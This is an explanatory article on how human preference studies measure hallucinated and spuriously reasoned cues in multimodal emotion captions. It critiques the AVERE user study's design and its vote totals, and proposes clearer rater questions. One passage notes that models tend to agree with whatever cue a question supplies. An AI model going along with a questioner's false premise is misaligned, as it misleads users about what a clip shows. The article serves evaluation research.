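# Human preference studies of hallucination in multimodal model captions: how they are designed, what they measure and where they fail

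## Hallucinated captions and why people are asked to judge them

A multimodal captioning model writes a description of an image, video or sound recording. Software for searching and editing video libraries relies on these captions, often without anyone watching the footage again, so a mistake in a caption stays with the clip. Researchers worry most about hallucination, which is caption content that is absent from the image, video or audio, or contradicts it. A common way to look for hallucination is a human preference study, in which people compare several models' captions of the same clip and choose the best one, or the one that contradicts the clip most.

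Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models*, describe how these models usually work. Separate encoders, which are neural networks that turn raw input into lists of numbers, process the pictures and the sound. Adapters convert the results into a form that a language model can read alongside an ordinary written instruction. The language model then writes the caption one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing at each step

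$$r_i = \arg\max_{r}\; \pi(r \mid Q, X, R_{<i})$$

where Q is the instruction, X is the clip, R with the subscript "<i" stands for the words already written, and π is the probability that the model assigns to each possible next token r. Only one of the three things behind the bar is the clip. A word can therefore be very probable because of the instruction and the words before it, whatever the camera recorded.

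### Three errors in one caption

*AVERE* (Chaubey, Pang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that separates the main kinds of error. A short clip shows a sad man with a downward gaze, furrowed brows and a slight frown, and the only sound is a single steady tone. A faulty caption correctly describes the sadness, frown and brows, but adds that the man is wiping tears from his eyes and audibly crying. It also presents the square pattern on the wall behind him as evidence of the gloomy mood.

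A cue is something seen or heard in a clip that a caption cites as evidence of an emotion, such as the man's frown. The tears and the crying are hallucinations, since he sheds no tears and makes no sound. The wall pattern is a spurious cue association because it is in the clip but has no bearing on the emotion the caption ties it to. An omission is something important in the clip that the caption leaves out, such as his downward gaze.

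Chaubey and colleagues class hallucinated cues as errors of perception and spurious associations as errors of reasoning. Anyone can check for a hallucinated cue, such as tears, by pausing the video, but judging whether an association is spurious, such as one between a wall and sadness, requires an opinion about emotions.

Researchers define hallucination differently. *Distorted or Fabricated?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it for video as fluent, plausible text that contradicts what a viewer can observe, including cases where a model identifies the right events but gets their order or number wrong. *EmotionHallucer* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader definition for emotion that also counts cues a model overlooks, so the missing gaze would be a hallucination. Omissions are worth counting separately because a five-word caption can hardly invent anything but leaves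 out nearly everything, and a single total would hide that. *NOAH* (2025), a test of video models, reports the share of captions with at least one hallucinated event and the share with at least one omitted event.

These errors are still common in recent models. For *Similar Scores, Opposite Failures* (Khedia, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators corrected six models' captions of 196 short clips in August 2026. The clips were mostly stock video and household activity, with the sound removed. The annotators accepted between 54.1% and 72.7% of the whole-clip summaries as written, depending on the model. When they checked the captions section by section, they found factual errors (such as a wrong object, action or count) in 33.9% of captions, important omissions in 17.9%, and unsupported inferences (emotions, intentions or causes asserted without support from the video) in 4.9%.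 Unsupported inferences are probably more common in captions that have to explain a feeling.

### Why emotional captions invite both errors

Language models learn from text which words tend to appear together, such as "tears" with "sadness" or "clapping" with "joy". Chaubey and colleagues call these learned expectations text priors. The formula above shows how they could cause hallucinations. Once a caption contains "sadness", "tears" becomes a likely continuation whether or not there are tears on the screen.

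To measure the effect, they wrote yes/no questions of the form "does this cue suggest this emotion?", where the cue was real, present but irrelevant, or invented to fit. Qwen 2.5 Omni, a small open model, correctly answered "no" to 30.1% of the questions about invented visual cues and 51.9% of those about irrelevant ones, where random guessing would score 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger commercial model of 2025, scored 59.8% on the two kinds together. These scores don't measure how often models hallucinate in captions, because the question itself supplies the invented cue. A model that tends to agree with whatever it is asked will do badly even if it would never have mentioned the cue unprompted.

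A training experiment in the same work gives better evidence about the cause. Chaubey and colleagues trained a model with a penalty on answers to which a language model would assign high probability from the text alone, without the clip. When they left out the penalty but kept the rest of the method, accuracy fell from 97.6% to 77.8% on invented cues and only from 92.7% to 87.1% on irrelevant cues. Text priors therefore seem to explain a good part of the errors with invented cues, such as the tears, and less of the errors with irrelevant cues, such as the wall pattern.

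Zeng, Song and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern in *Multi-Faceted Evaluation and Mitigation of Emotion Hallucinations in MLLMs*. In the output of three models, hallucinated pairs of emotion words were concentrated among words that often occur together. *DSPO* (2026) suggests another reason. Emotional cues tend to be faint (a tiny movement of the face, the lighting of a room), and a model that cannot detect them often fabricates visual facts to suit its conclusion about the emotion. The researchers inferred this rather than measuring it directly, but it fits the sad man well, whose actual cues are a lowered gaze and a slight frown. Huang, Zhang and colleagues also list cases in which sound misleads a model, so that it infers an emotion from the tone of voice and ignores the face.

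Emotion is the other source of trouble, because it often has no single correct reading. Wu and colleagues give the example of rain, which may please a farmer and disappoint a child. They also cite FI, a collection of photographs labelled with the emotion they evoke. Its makers required a majority vote and kept only 25.9% of the candidate images. *Expression perceptive fields explain individual differences in the recognition of facial emotions* points to growing evidence that healthy adults also vary a great deal in how they interpret facial expressions.

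Psychologists disagree about why. Traditional basic emotions theory holds that a few emotions have characteristic expressions, which an observer can read off the face whatever the surroundings. According to the theory of constructed emotion, people instead make a best guess from the face and its context together, as the meta-analysis *Interactions between faces and visual context in emotion perception* explains. If the second theory is right, whether a cue is spurious is sometimes a matter of degree. A patterned wall is clearly spurious, but if the sad man were standing in a hospital corridor, many viewers would take the corridor as a fair clue to his mood, while others would call it irrelevant.

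Zeng and colleagues split each model's description of an emotional clip into separate claims and had other models check each claim against the clip. Across 19 models, between 14.9% and 42.2% of the claims failed. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model that processes video but not audio, got 5.7% of its claims about observable cues wrong, compared with 18.9% of its claims about what the person feels and why. Some of that gap may come from weak reasoning and some from the checker and the model interpreting the same face differently, but the percentages alone don't separate the two.

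### Why a written reference is a poor yardstick

The cheapest way to grade a caption is to compare it with a reference, a description of the clip that is treated as correct. BLEU, a score borrowed from machine translation, counts how many short runs of words the two texts share. CIDEr also compares short runs of words but gives more weight to unusual ones. Both suit one-sentence captions, because there are a limited number of ways to write "a dog catches a ball".

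*CapProbe* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) explains that scoring captions by the words they share with a reference fails for long captions, because many valid descriptions share few words and a caption can share many words with the reference while getting its facts wrong. If the reference gives a sad man "furrowed brows" and "a slight frown", an accurate caption reading "his eyes stay on the floor and his mouth turns down at the corners" earns almost no credit. A caption that contains both phrases earns credit for them even if it also invents tears.

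Khedia and colleagues scored each model's caption against approved descriptions of the same clip and tested whether the captions that annotators had accepted scored higher than the ones they had rejected. They measured this with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen accepted caption outscores a randomly chosen rejected one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. BLEU reached 0.510 and a CIDEr-style score reached 0.528, while preferring the shorter caption reached 0.524. BLEU also ranked Qwen3.8-27B third of the six models, while the annotators ranked it last.

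The test was hard because annotators rejected a summary for any material error, and in about a third of the rejections the correction changed fewer than six words of a text that typically ran to about 85. A count of shared words barely changes when "left" becomes "right". Hallucination poses the same problem, since a caption can contain one invented detail and otherwise be faithful.

A language model can compare meanings instead of words, so it handles paraphrases, but this does not help when the reference leaves something out. When Chaubey and colleagues had GPT-4o score emotional descriptions, a cue counted as hallucinated if it appeared in the caption but not in the reference. *video-SALMONN 2* (2025) describes the same rule for events, which are checked against a reference list. If the sad man's shoulders are slumped but the reference does not mention it, a caption that does will lose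 marks for a true observation.

Fuller references are hard to write for emotion. Lian, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *EmoPrefer* that feelings show in the face, hands, head, posture and voice, so a complete and accurate description is expensive to produce and seldom achieved in practice. There is also no single right selection of cues. Zeng and colleagues note that one model may infer anger from a raised voice and another from a frown, and both can be right.

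### What raters can be asked to do

A rater who watches the clip can judge a caption without a reference. The rater can see that the man is not crying, and can accept a mention of slumped shoulders even if no reference includes it. This is the main argument for asking people, and it holds even though they often disagree. When Lian and colleagues had three trained annotators choose the better of two emotional descriptions, any two of them agreed about 69% of the time, excluding ties.

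Researchers put the task to raters in four ways:

- Raters can pick one caption from a set, as 40 crowdworkers did for Chaubey and colleagues when they chose the best captions and the most inconsistent one.
- They can rank all the captions of a clip, which is how the evaluators in *From Vision To Language through Graph of Events in Space and Time* (2025) compared anonymized descriptions for qualities such as richness and factual correctness.
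- They can rate each caption separately, as in *VELA* (2025), where people judged long image captions on three aspects, among them descriptiveness and fluency.
- They can mark the errors in each caption, and *Hallucination Localization in Video Captioning* (2025) provides 1,167 pairs of videos and captions with the hallucinated passages marked in this way.

Picking a preferred caption is quick and easy to explain, and the result is simple to report as how often one model's captions beat another's. But a developer choosing a captioning model usually wants to know how many of its captions will describe things that aren't in the image. How much can the developer learn about that from raters' preferences?

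## A worked case: 40 raters, six models and three questions

Chaubey and colleagues' user study for *AVERE* included a question about inconsistencies with the video to test for hallucination, so it is a good example of what a developer can learn from raters' choices. The study is small, and most of what the researchers say about it is in one paragraph of an appendix.

### How the study worked

Chaubey and colleagues recruited 40 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, and built the survey with Qualtrics, an online questionnaire tool. They drew clips at random from EMER, a collection of short emotional videos. Raters saw each clip with captions from different models, without the models' names, and made three choices:

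- the caption that best describes the person's emotional state
- the caption that best associates the emotion with what can be seen and heard
- the worst caption, with the most inconsistencies with the video.

A judgment is one rater's answer to one question about one clip. A model's vote share is the percentage of judgments in which raters picked its caption. In a forced choice, raters must pick exactly one caption and cannot call a tie or choose none. The questions here seem to be forced choices, since the description refers to picking the best or worst caption.

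Four of the six models (VideoLLaMA 2, OLA, VITA 1.5 and Qwen 2.5 Omni) are open, general-purpose models that take in both video and sound. The fifth, EmotionLLaMA, specializes in recognizing and explaining emotions. The sixth, AVERE, is the researchers' own. They kept most of EmotionLLaMA's design, replaced its visual and audio encoders, and trained the new model on EmotionLLaMA's data plus more emotional clips.

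They then added a final training step on 41,687 examples, written largely by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each example pairs a good answer with two bad ones, one containing a hallucinated cue and the other a spurious cue association. This step therefore trained AVERE to avoid the errors that two of the survey's questions cover.

This choice of models limits the conclusions the votes can support. Chaubey and colleagues left out their own base model, which had all of AVERE's training except the last step. If raters prefer AVERE to Qwen 2.5 Omni, the reason could be either that last step or the earlier training on emotional clips, which the general-purpose models did not share. They also left out Gemini 2.5, which they tested elsewhere in the paper, so the results compare AVERE only with other open models.

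### The clips

*Explainable Multimodal Emotion Recognition* (Lian, Sun and colleagues, 2023) introduced EMER, a set of 332 clips from the larger MER2023 dataset. According to *MERBench* (2024), MER2023 is a Chinese dataset cut from films and television series. Its makers kept only clips with a single speaker, so that other voices would not confuse the labellers.

The EMER clips are very short, averaging 3.78 seconds according to Chaubey and colleagues. *Pioneering Multimodal Emotion Recognition in the Era of Large Models* (2025) reports an average of 3.9 seconds and a range of 0.2 to 22.1 seconds for OV-MERD, which also has 332 clips and seems to be the same set with more emotion labels. Twenty of those clips are so short that they come without sound. *MER 2024* (2024), which describes an extension of MER2023, explains that a clip can be too short to convey its full meaning or so long that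 the emotion changes partway through. The extension therefore includes only clips of 2 to 16 seconds, and some OV-MERD clips fall outside those limits.

Each EMER clip also has a written description of the emotion and the evidence for it, which researchers use as a reference description. Lian and colleagues first tried having people write down the visual and vocal clues from scratch, but the results were short and incomplete, so they brought in language models:

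1. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, looked at three frames from each clip and described the face, body language and surroundings. It could not process the sound, so it worked from the subtitle instead.
2. People checked these clues in two rounds, removing errors and repetitions and adding what was missing. Some of the errors were hallucinations.
3. GPT-3.5, a text-only model, used the checked clues to work out what the subtitle implied about the speaker's feelings. The researchers then combined all the clues into one description.
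4. GPT-3.5 translated the descriptions from Chinese into English.

*OV-MER* (Lian, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version of this process in more detail. Annotators had to pass a test on 12 clips that five earlier annotators had fully agreed on, and no one took part in both rounds of checks. But the text was not checked after GPT-3.5 had merged the clues, because the researchers considered its output consistently reasonable. *Emotion-Coherent Reasoning for Multimodal LLMs via Emotional Rationale Verifier* (2025) calls EMER "human-annotated", which is only partly true.

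The descriptions capture the overall emotion well. Given only the description, GPT-3.5 picked the same emotion as MER2023's label for 93.48% of the clips. But this is only weak evidence that each of the visual clues in a description, about five on average, is in the clip.

Mistakes in these descriptions should not have affected the user study, because raters compared the captions with the video. The language of the clips is a bigger worry, because the speech is in Chinese, the sample captions are in English, and Chaubey and colleagues do not say whether the raters understood Chinese or saw translated subtitles.

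An experiment by Lian and colleagues suggests how much a rater might miss. They wrote descriptions from some or all of the evidence and scored how well the emotions in them matched the final labels. Descriptions based on the picture alone scored 60.67, those based on the voice and subtitle 65.42, and those based on everything 80.05. A rater who knows no Chinese can still hear an angry tone, but cannot tell whether a caption reports the conversation correctly.

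### Captions for two of the clips

Chaubey and colleagues print the six models' captions for two EMER clips, though they do not say whether raters saw these two. They had asked each model to describe "the audiovisual content relevant to emotion in detail". According to EMER's description, the first clip shows a young woman smiling as she teases someone about where they have been. The second shows a woman frowning and arguing, with an urgent voice. Chaubey and colleagues also give the full captions on the paper's project page, and these fragments show how much they differ:

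| Model | Smiling woman | Arguing woman |
|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA 2 | "from the movie 'Crazy Eyes'" | "crying and talking on the phone" |
| OLA | "expression is neutral" | "distress or contemplation" |
| VITA 1.5 | "speaks directly to the camera" | "a sense of distress or sadness" |
| Qwen 2.5 Omni | "maybe even a little bit of anger" | "Her eyes are downcast" |
| EmotionLLaMA | "laughing while watching a video" | "with tears in her eyes" |
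| AVERE | "her smile and slightly raised eyebrows" | "furrowed brows, a tense mouth" |

AVERE is the only one of the six models that identifies the arguing woman's anger. EmotionLLaMA correctly describes the smiling woman as happy but hallucinates that she is watching a video. For the arguing woman, it hallucinates tears and a second video, of another woman crying.

A caption can be bad without containing an invented cue. OLA's caption for the arguing woman describes her hair, her sweater and a blurred background, and its main fault is that it takes her mood for "concern or deep thought". When the researchers colour-coded these captions, they marked both hallucinated cues and incorrect emotions in red. Raters may also have grouped the two together. Someone looking for the caption with the most inconsistencies could reasonably choose one that calls an angry woman sad, even if every object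 and movement in it is real.

The fragments also suggest that removing the models' names did not make the captions fully anonymous. Both of AVERE's captions begin "The predicted emotion in the given video is", while both of Qwen 2.5 Omni's begin with "Well" and end by asking the reader a question. After a few clips, a rater could probably tell which captions came from the same model. When raters were looking for the best description of an emotion, AVERE may also have won votes for its style, because it states the emotion in its first sentence.

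Raters also had a lot to read. The six captions for the clip of the smiling woman total about 410 words, though the clip probably lasts a few seconds.

### The results

The table gives the vote shares that Chaubey and colleagues report, with the models sorted by the last column and a row of totals added. Higher shares are better in the first two columns and worse in the last.

| Model | Best for emotion | Best for cues | Most inconsistent |
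|---|---:|---:|---:|
| EmotionLLaMA | 1.89% | 11.53% | 68.61% |
| VideoLLaMA 2 | 9.82% | 0.75% | 15.38% |
| Qwen 2.5 Omni | 10.75% | 18.57% | 10.13% |
| VITA 1.5 | 11.60% | 17.25% | 6.04% |
| OLA | 9.36% | 7.46% | 5.58% |
| AVERE | 54.74% | 43.35% | 4.67% |
| Total | 98.16% | 98.91% | 110.41% |

Chaubey and colleagues conclude from these figures that raters chose their model most often for describing the emotion and connecting it with cues, and least often for inconsistencies.

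On the emotion question, AVERE received more than four times as many votes as VITA 1.5, the runner-up. AVERE also led clearly on cues, although raters preferred another model's caption in more than half of those judgments. If all six captions had been equally good, each would have received about 16.7% of the votes.

Some models did much better on one question than on the other. VideoLLaMA 2 won 9.82% of the votes for emotion but hardly any for cues, perhaps because its captions mention few. Its caption for the smiling woman mentions a "serious expression" and a dimly lit room, then describes the film. EmotionLLaMA won only 1.89% for emotion but 11.53% for cues. Its captions list "clues" and what each one suggests, which could appeal to raters looking for connections even when some of the clues are false. Two sample clips are too few to confirm either explanation, but the vote shares suggest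 that raters treated the two questions as different.

EmotionLLaMA's 68.61% for inconsistencies stands out in the table, but Chaubey and colleagues don't say whether its captions in the survey were generated with subtitles, which could help explain the figure. EmotionLLaMA is designed to receive the subtitle as text along with the video. Elsewhere in the paper, they tested it with and without subtitles, and GPT-4o scored its captions much worse for hallucination without them. Neither of its sample captions in the survey mentions what the woman says, which would fit the version without subtitles. If the survey used that version, raters were judging captions produced without one of the model's normal inputs.

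### A column that adds up to 110%

If every rater picks exactly one caption each time, the vote shares for a question must add up to 100%, but none of the three columns does. Rounding six figures to two decimal places can change their total by at most 0.03 percentage points, so it can't explain the differences. The columns for emotion and cues fall short by 1.84 and 1.09 points, possibly because some raters skipped a question. The column for inconsistencies adds up to 110.41%, which is impossible if raters can pick only one caption.

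The survey may have let raters tick several captions, although the researchers describe raters picking the single worst one. An extra tick in about one judgment in ten would be enough to explain why the inconsistency column is too high, and raters could easily have wanted one when two captions contradicted the video. People looking for the best caption have less reason to tick two, which would explain why only that column is too high.

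Another possibility is an averaging error. Chaubey and colleagues call the figures "the average percent of times each model is selected" but don't say what they averaged over. If each of the 40 raters had judged ten clips, there would be 400 judgments per question and every vote share would be a multiple of 0.25%, but the emotion column includes 9.82%. No equal number of clips per rater below 50 can produce both that figure and the 10.75% in the same column. The researchers therefore probably averaged over raters or clips with unequal numbers of judgments.

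Averaging over unequal groups would still not push a total above 100%. Let p with the subscripts g and m be the percentage of votes that model m received in group g, where a group is all the judgments by one rater or all those about one clip, and let G be the number of groups. If the votes within each group add up to 100%, so do the averages:

$$\sum_{m=1}^{6}\left(\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} p_{gm}\right)=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\left(\sum_{m=1}^{6} p_{gm}\right)=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}100=100$$

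The total can differ from 100% only if the researchers calculated the models' averages over different groups. That could happen if raters saw only some of the six captions for each clip, and each model's average covered only the clips where its caption appeared. But this would tend to raise all three totals, and two of them are below 100%.

A misprint is also possible. For example, if EmotionLLaMA's share were really 58.61%, the column would add up to 100.41%, which is much closer to 100% but still too high. The same figures appear in the main text and the appendix, so any misprint was probably already there when the researchers copied the table.

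The later pages from Chaubey and colleagues don't resolve this question, though the raw votes would. The project page repeats the paper's benchmark results but omits the user study, and the news on their model's download page, which runs to March 2026, lists no correction.

The uncertainty matters much more for some conclusions than for others. AVERE leads by 43 points on emotion and by almost 25 on cues, so the small shortfalls in those columns hardly matter. For inconsistencies, EmotionLLaMA is 53 points ahead of VideoLLaMA 2, and none of the likely explanations would change its place as the model raters picked most. AVERE's place as the model they picked least is far less secure, because it is only 0.91 points below OLA and 1.37 below VITA 1.5 in a column whose total is more than 10 points too high. This comparison bears most directly on whether AVERE hallucinates less than its best competitors,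 and the study can't settle it, even leaving aside whether such small gaps could be due to chance.

### What the researchers do not report

The paper's text does not give the number of clips, judgments per clip or judgments per rater. If each of the 40 raters judged five clips, there would be 200 judgments per question, and with 30 clips each there would be 1,200. Small differences between models would be more reliable with 1,200 judgments, but the percentages would look equally precise in both cases. Chaubey and colleagues report no confidence intervals, which would have shown how much each percentage might change with a different sample of raters and clips.

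The paper also does not report how often raters agreed with one another. Suppose AVERE received 55% of the votes for emotion. Raters might have chosen it almost unanimously on about half of the clips and almost never on the rest, or they might have split 55 to 45 on every clip. A developer would want to know which, because in the first case AVERE reliably does badly on some kinds of clip.

The researchers also do not say what order the captions appeared in. If the survey always listed the models in the same order, a habit of favouring captions near the top would have given the same models an advantage every time. The researchers may well have shuffled the captions for each rater, which would have spread that advantage evenly.

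They also don't mention attention checks, which are questions with known answers that reveal whether someone is clicking at random. They do describe using such checks in a separate survey, in which 471 people verified the benchmark's questions. Those participants also took a preliminary test of emotional intelligence and saw English subtitles for videos in other languages. The researchers may have taken the same precautions with the 40 raters and left them out of the one-paragraph description. Subtitles in particular would have made a real difference on clips in Chinese.

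Finally, the text summarizes the three questions without giving their exact wording or instructions. The appendix includes a screenshot of the survey, but the accompanying text does not state how the researchers explained "inconsistencies" to raters, or whether they were supposed to count a wrong emotion as one.

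## Choosing the criteria and wording the questions

The raters in the *AVERE* study judged captions on emotional content, cue association and inconsistency with the video. A question catches an error only if noticing the error would change the rater's answer. By this test, all three questions miss some errors, and the errors missed by the first two include hallucinations. Better wording would catch many of the missed errors.

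### Emotional content

The first question asks for the caption that best describes the person's emotional state. A rater has to decide what the person feels, work out which emotion each caption attributes to them, and pick the closest match. The question catches captions that name the wrong emotion, such as those that describe the arguing woman as sad, and captions too vague to name any.

The question about emotional state does not catch invented evidence. The faulty caption of the sad man gets his emotion right, so a rater thinking only about his emotional state has no reason to mark it down for the invented tears. EmotionLLaMA's caption for the smiling woman has the same problem. It cites a video she is supposedly watching and a book in her hands, but the only books in the reference description printed by Chaubey and colleagues are in a stack to one side. Invented evidence may even win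 votes on this question, because weeping suggests more sadness than a slight frown does.

A human study in *Emotion-Coherent Reasoning for Multimodal LLMs via Emotional Rationale Verifier* has this weakness too. Twenty raters watched clips and answered the question "How well does this explanation reflect the emotion in the video?" on a scale from 1 ("does not reflect the emotion in the video at all") to 5 ("reflects the emotion in the video very well"). Neither the question nor the scale labels cover whether the evidence in the explanation is real.

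The researchers used 14 explanations from their own model and 14 from an earlier one, R1-Omni, all of which conveyed the correct emotion. Their model averaged 3.52 against R1-Omni's 3.42 and won 53.6% of the comparisons, which would be seven and a half wins over 14 clips. The scores may be so close because the researchers had already excluded explanations that conveyed the wrong emotion, which were the ones the question was best suited to detect. They conclude that their model's explanations are more "emotionally grounded", but a model that supported every correct emotion with an invented detail, such as a frown, could have scored just as well.

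A better version of the question would be:

> Before you read the captions, write down in a word or two what the person is feeling. Then choose the caption that names this feeling most accurately. Ignore the reasons the captions give.

Raters who write down an answer before reading the captions have to interpret the clip without a caption suggesting an emotion to them. Researchers can also use these answers to find clips that people interpret differently. The question's last sentence narrows its scope, which helps keep readers from mistaking the result for evidence about cues.

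### Cue association

For the second question, the rater picks the caption that best associates the emotion with what can be seen and heard. This is much more work. The rater has to find the cues in each caption, check that each cue is in the clip, and decide whether it is relevant to the emotion. Then the rater has to weigh the captions, for example one with two good cues against one with four good cues and a bad one.

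The question is well suited to catching spurious cue associations. For example, several models' captions mention the dim lighting around the smiling woman. OLA's caption links it to a somber mood, while a caption from AVERE's base model (not in the survey) says the dim background suggests "overall positivity". A cue that can support opposite moods is poor evidence for either, and a rater who thinks about the connection will probably notice this.

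Invented cues are harder to catch because they often fit the emotion well. Chaubey and colleagues illustrate their training data with three explanations of a man's anger. The good one cites his wide eyes, drawn-together eyebrows and bared teeth. The spurious one says his green sweater matches the room and hints at anger. The hallucinated one says his clenched fists reflect "a strong feeling of anger". Someone who has not checked the video would find the fists at least as convincing as the eyebrows.

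The fists are convincing because the researchers had Gemini write hallucinated cues that suit the emotion. Text priors push captioning models towards the same kind of mistake. A rater who judges only how well the cue fits the emotion will therefore tend to favour the hallucinations that models are most likely to produce. This may have helped EmotionLLaMA on the cue question, even though it did poorly on inconsistencies.

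The most informative solution is to list the cues in each caption and ask two questions about each one:

> Can you see or hear this in the clip?
>
> If so, does it help to show what the person is feeling?

A "no" to the first question identifies a hallucination, and a "no" to the second identifies a spurious cue association. Raters seem able to make such checks. Chaubey and colleagues had 90 people check 1,000 of their generated training examples, at least three to each example. A majority accepted 895 of the answers written to contain a spurious association and 856 of those written to contain a hallucinated cue. The rest could be mistakes by Gemini or the raters.

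Checking every cue takes time, and a study that can afford only one choice per clip could ask this instead:

> Choose the caption that best explains the emotion using only things you can see or hear in the clip. Do not choose a caption that mentions something that isn't there, however well it fits the emotion.

Raters would also need a way to answer "none of them", because every caption for a clip might contain an invented cue.

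### Inconsistency with the video

The third question asks raters to pick the worst caption, meaning the one with the most inconsistencies with the video. It is the only one of the three that asks about hallucination directly. To answer it properly, a rater has to check every statement in every caption, including those about clothes and furniture that have nothing to do with emotion. The question does not catch spurious associations, since a caption that mentions the pattern on the sad man's wall is consistent with the video.

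The bigger problem is the ambiguity of "inconsistencies", which goes beyond whether a wrong emotion counts. "Worst" could also simply mean the least useful. The captions for the smiling woman show how much depends on the interpretation. Going by the reference description, a rater could reasonably choose any of four models:

| What the rater looks for | A caption the rater might choose | Reason |
|---|---|---|
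| The most false details | EmotionLLaMA | She is laughing at a video and holding a book |
| The most serious error | VideoLLaMA 2 | The scene comes from a film called "Crazy Eyes" |
| The wrong emotion | Qwen 2.5 Omni | She seems surprised or a little angry |
| The most important omission | VITA 1.5 | The caption names no emotion and ignores her tone of voice |

If raters interpret the question differently, their votes measure a mixture of these things, and researchers cannot separate them afterwards.

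Researchers use the word inconsistently too. Das Adhikary, Hazra and Chakrabarti (2026), in *ProCap*, present a method that corrects video captions by adding important objects they have left out. They evaluate it with an automatic score called Temporal Inconsistency and with a survey in which people rate "inconsistency". In the survey, the word means information that is incorrect, hallucinated or unsupported by the video. The automatic score measures omissions instead. If n objects stay on screen long enough to count as significant, and the caption mentions m of them, the two automatic scores are

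$$\text{completeness}=\frac{m}{n},\qquad \text{inconsistency}=\frac{n-m}{n}=1-\text{completeness}$$

A caption that mentions every significant object, plus an elephant that isn't in the clip, would get a perfect inconsistency score of 0. The two meanings of "inconsistency" also produce different results. On one of the two datasets, the method's short captions scored about 12% worse on automatic inconsistency than captions from mPLUG-2, an existing model, but people in the survey rated them about 35% better on inconsistency. The two tests used different sets of clips, which may explain some of the difference, but someone who compared the results without reading the definitions would be confused.

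A clearer version of the *AVERE* question would settle each of these points for the rater:

> Choose the caption that makes the most false statements about what can be seen or heard in the clip. Count each false detail once, whether it is large or small. Do not count anything the caption leaves out, and do not count the emotion it names.

The first question already covers wrong emotions, so leaving them out here avoids counting the same error twice. Counting does put long captions at a disadvantage, since they make more statements that could be false, so researchers should report the length of each model's captions alongside the votes. They could cover severity with a separate question:

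> Which caption would give the most mistaken idea of the clip to someone who has not seen it?

### One overall vote or separate questions

Another option is to ask raters for a single overall preference and tell them how to treat hallucinations. *CapArena* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2025) did this for detailed captions of everyday photographs, written by 14 models and by people. Annotators saw an image with two captions and chose the better one.

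The researchers first asked annotators to score each caption from 1 to 5. Most captions covered the main content of the image, so annotators found it hard to give precise scores, and their scores were inconsistent with one another. The researchers then switched to having annotators compare pairs of captions, tested the task on 100 captions, drafted guidelines and refined them in workshops with the annotators. Under the guidelines, annotators should favor precise and informative captions, and a description of something clearly absent from the image "should be significantly penalized". Annotators should not treat longer captions as inherently better, and they can declare a tie.

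Between October 2024 and February 2025, Cheng and colleagues collected 6,522 comparisons, which took an average of 142 seconds each and about 257 hours in total. Different annotators judged 400 of the pairs, and their agreement was 0.782 (roughly, they gave the same answer 78% of the time). With ties included, agreement was 0.683 overall, ranging from 0.810 for models far apart in the ranking to 0.620 for the closest ones. The annotators were graduate students in language processing, including the paper's first four authors, so a study with crowdworkers may not reach the same agreement.

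A vote does not record the annotator's reason, which is its main drawback for finding hallucinations. In one comparison, a caption that described the figure in a mural as a spiritual figure beat one that called it a woman, which the researchers considered accurate but less informative. In another, a caption that mentioned the damage to a car beat one that falsely said the car had no apparent damage. Each result counts as one win, though only the second losing caption contained a false statement.

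The guidelines also leave annotators to decide how many correct details make up for an invented one. Cheng and colleagues attribute most of the remaining disagreement to different views about which parts of an image matter. An overall vote makes sense for a developer who wants to know which captions people prefer, but the resulting ranking does not show whether a model placed highly because its captions are accurate or because they are detailed.

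An older study shows how much a single question can miss. In *View Selection for 3D Captioning via Diffusion Ranking*, Luo, Johnson and Lee (2024) compared captions from their new method for describing 3D models of objects with human-written captions and with captions from Cap3D, an earlier automatic method. Crowdworkers judged which of two captions described the object's type, appearance and structure more accurately and, in a separate task, which was less prone to incorrect information or hallucinations. Both tasks used a scale from 1 (strongly prefer the left caption) to 5 (strongly prefer the right one), with 3 as a tie. They hired 46 workers and collected more than 10,000 ratings for each task.

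| Captions compared with the new ones | Quality: won | Quality: lost | Hallucination: won | Hallucination: lost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Human-written | 31.9% | 62.1% | 39.9% | 46.4% |
| Cap3D | 32.7% | 60.2% | 25.8% | 63.9% |

The human-written captions and Cap3D's did almost equally badly against the new captions on quality. The human-written captions came fairly close to the new ones on hallucination, though, while Cap3D's lost by a wide margin. The human-written captions were usually shorter than the new ones, so they probably lost on quality largely because they gave less detail. If Luo and colleagues had asked only about quality, they could not have distinguished captions that lack detail from captions that contain hallucinations. The models in this study are now several generations old, but the reason for asking about hallucination separately still applies.

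Separate questions can also ask for ratings instead of comparisons. Das Adhikary and colleagues showed 110 proficient English speakers video clips from a set of 100, each with five captions in random order. The participants rated each caption from 1 to 5 for completeness (how well it covered the important objects, people and events) and for inconsistency. The method's short captions (up to 12 words) and long captions (15 to 20 words) both averaged 4.00 for completeness, but the long captions averaged about 16% lower for inconsistency, which is better. As in Luo and colleagues' study, the second question showed a difference that the first did not.

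Ratings also let a rater give all five captions a bad score, which picking a winner does not. But they are easy to misread. The paper's abstract claims a reduction in hallucination of up to 45% compared with mPLUG-2, but that figure is the reduction in an average score on a scale that starts at 1. A drop from 3 to 1.65 would be a 45% reduction, but it would not mean that the captions contained 45% fewer hallucinations. Only the two ends of the scale were labelled, so participants had to decide for themselves how much false information deserved a 3.

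Asking about hallucination separately is better for a study meant to measure it. Researchers who also want to know which caption people would rather use can add an overall vote, as long as they report the two results separately.

### Several questions on one page

Separate questions help only if raters answer each one independently. In the *AVERE* survey, raters answered all three questions about the same captions, so their answer to one question may have influenced their answer to another, an effect called carry-over. For example, someone who has just picked a caption as the best description of an emotion may be inclined to pick it again for cues and reluctant to call it the most inconsistent.

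A simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose raters never chose the same caption as both the best for emotion and the most inconsistent, but otherwise picked the most inconsistent one at random. AVERE won 54.74% of the votes for emotion, so it could be picked as most inconsistent only in the remaining 45.26% of cases, where it would be one of five candidates:

$$(1-0.5474)\times\frac{1}{5}\approx 9.1\%$$

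The same calculation gives 18.1% for OLA, which won far fewer votes for emotion. Carry-over alone would make AVERE look half as inconsistent as OLA, even if their captions contained the same number of errors.

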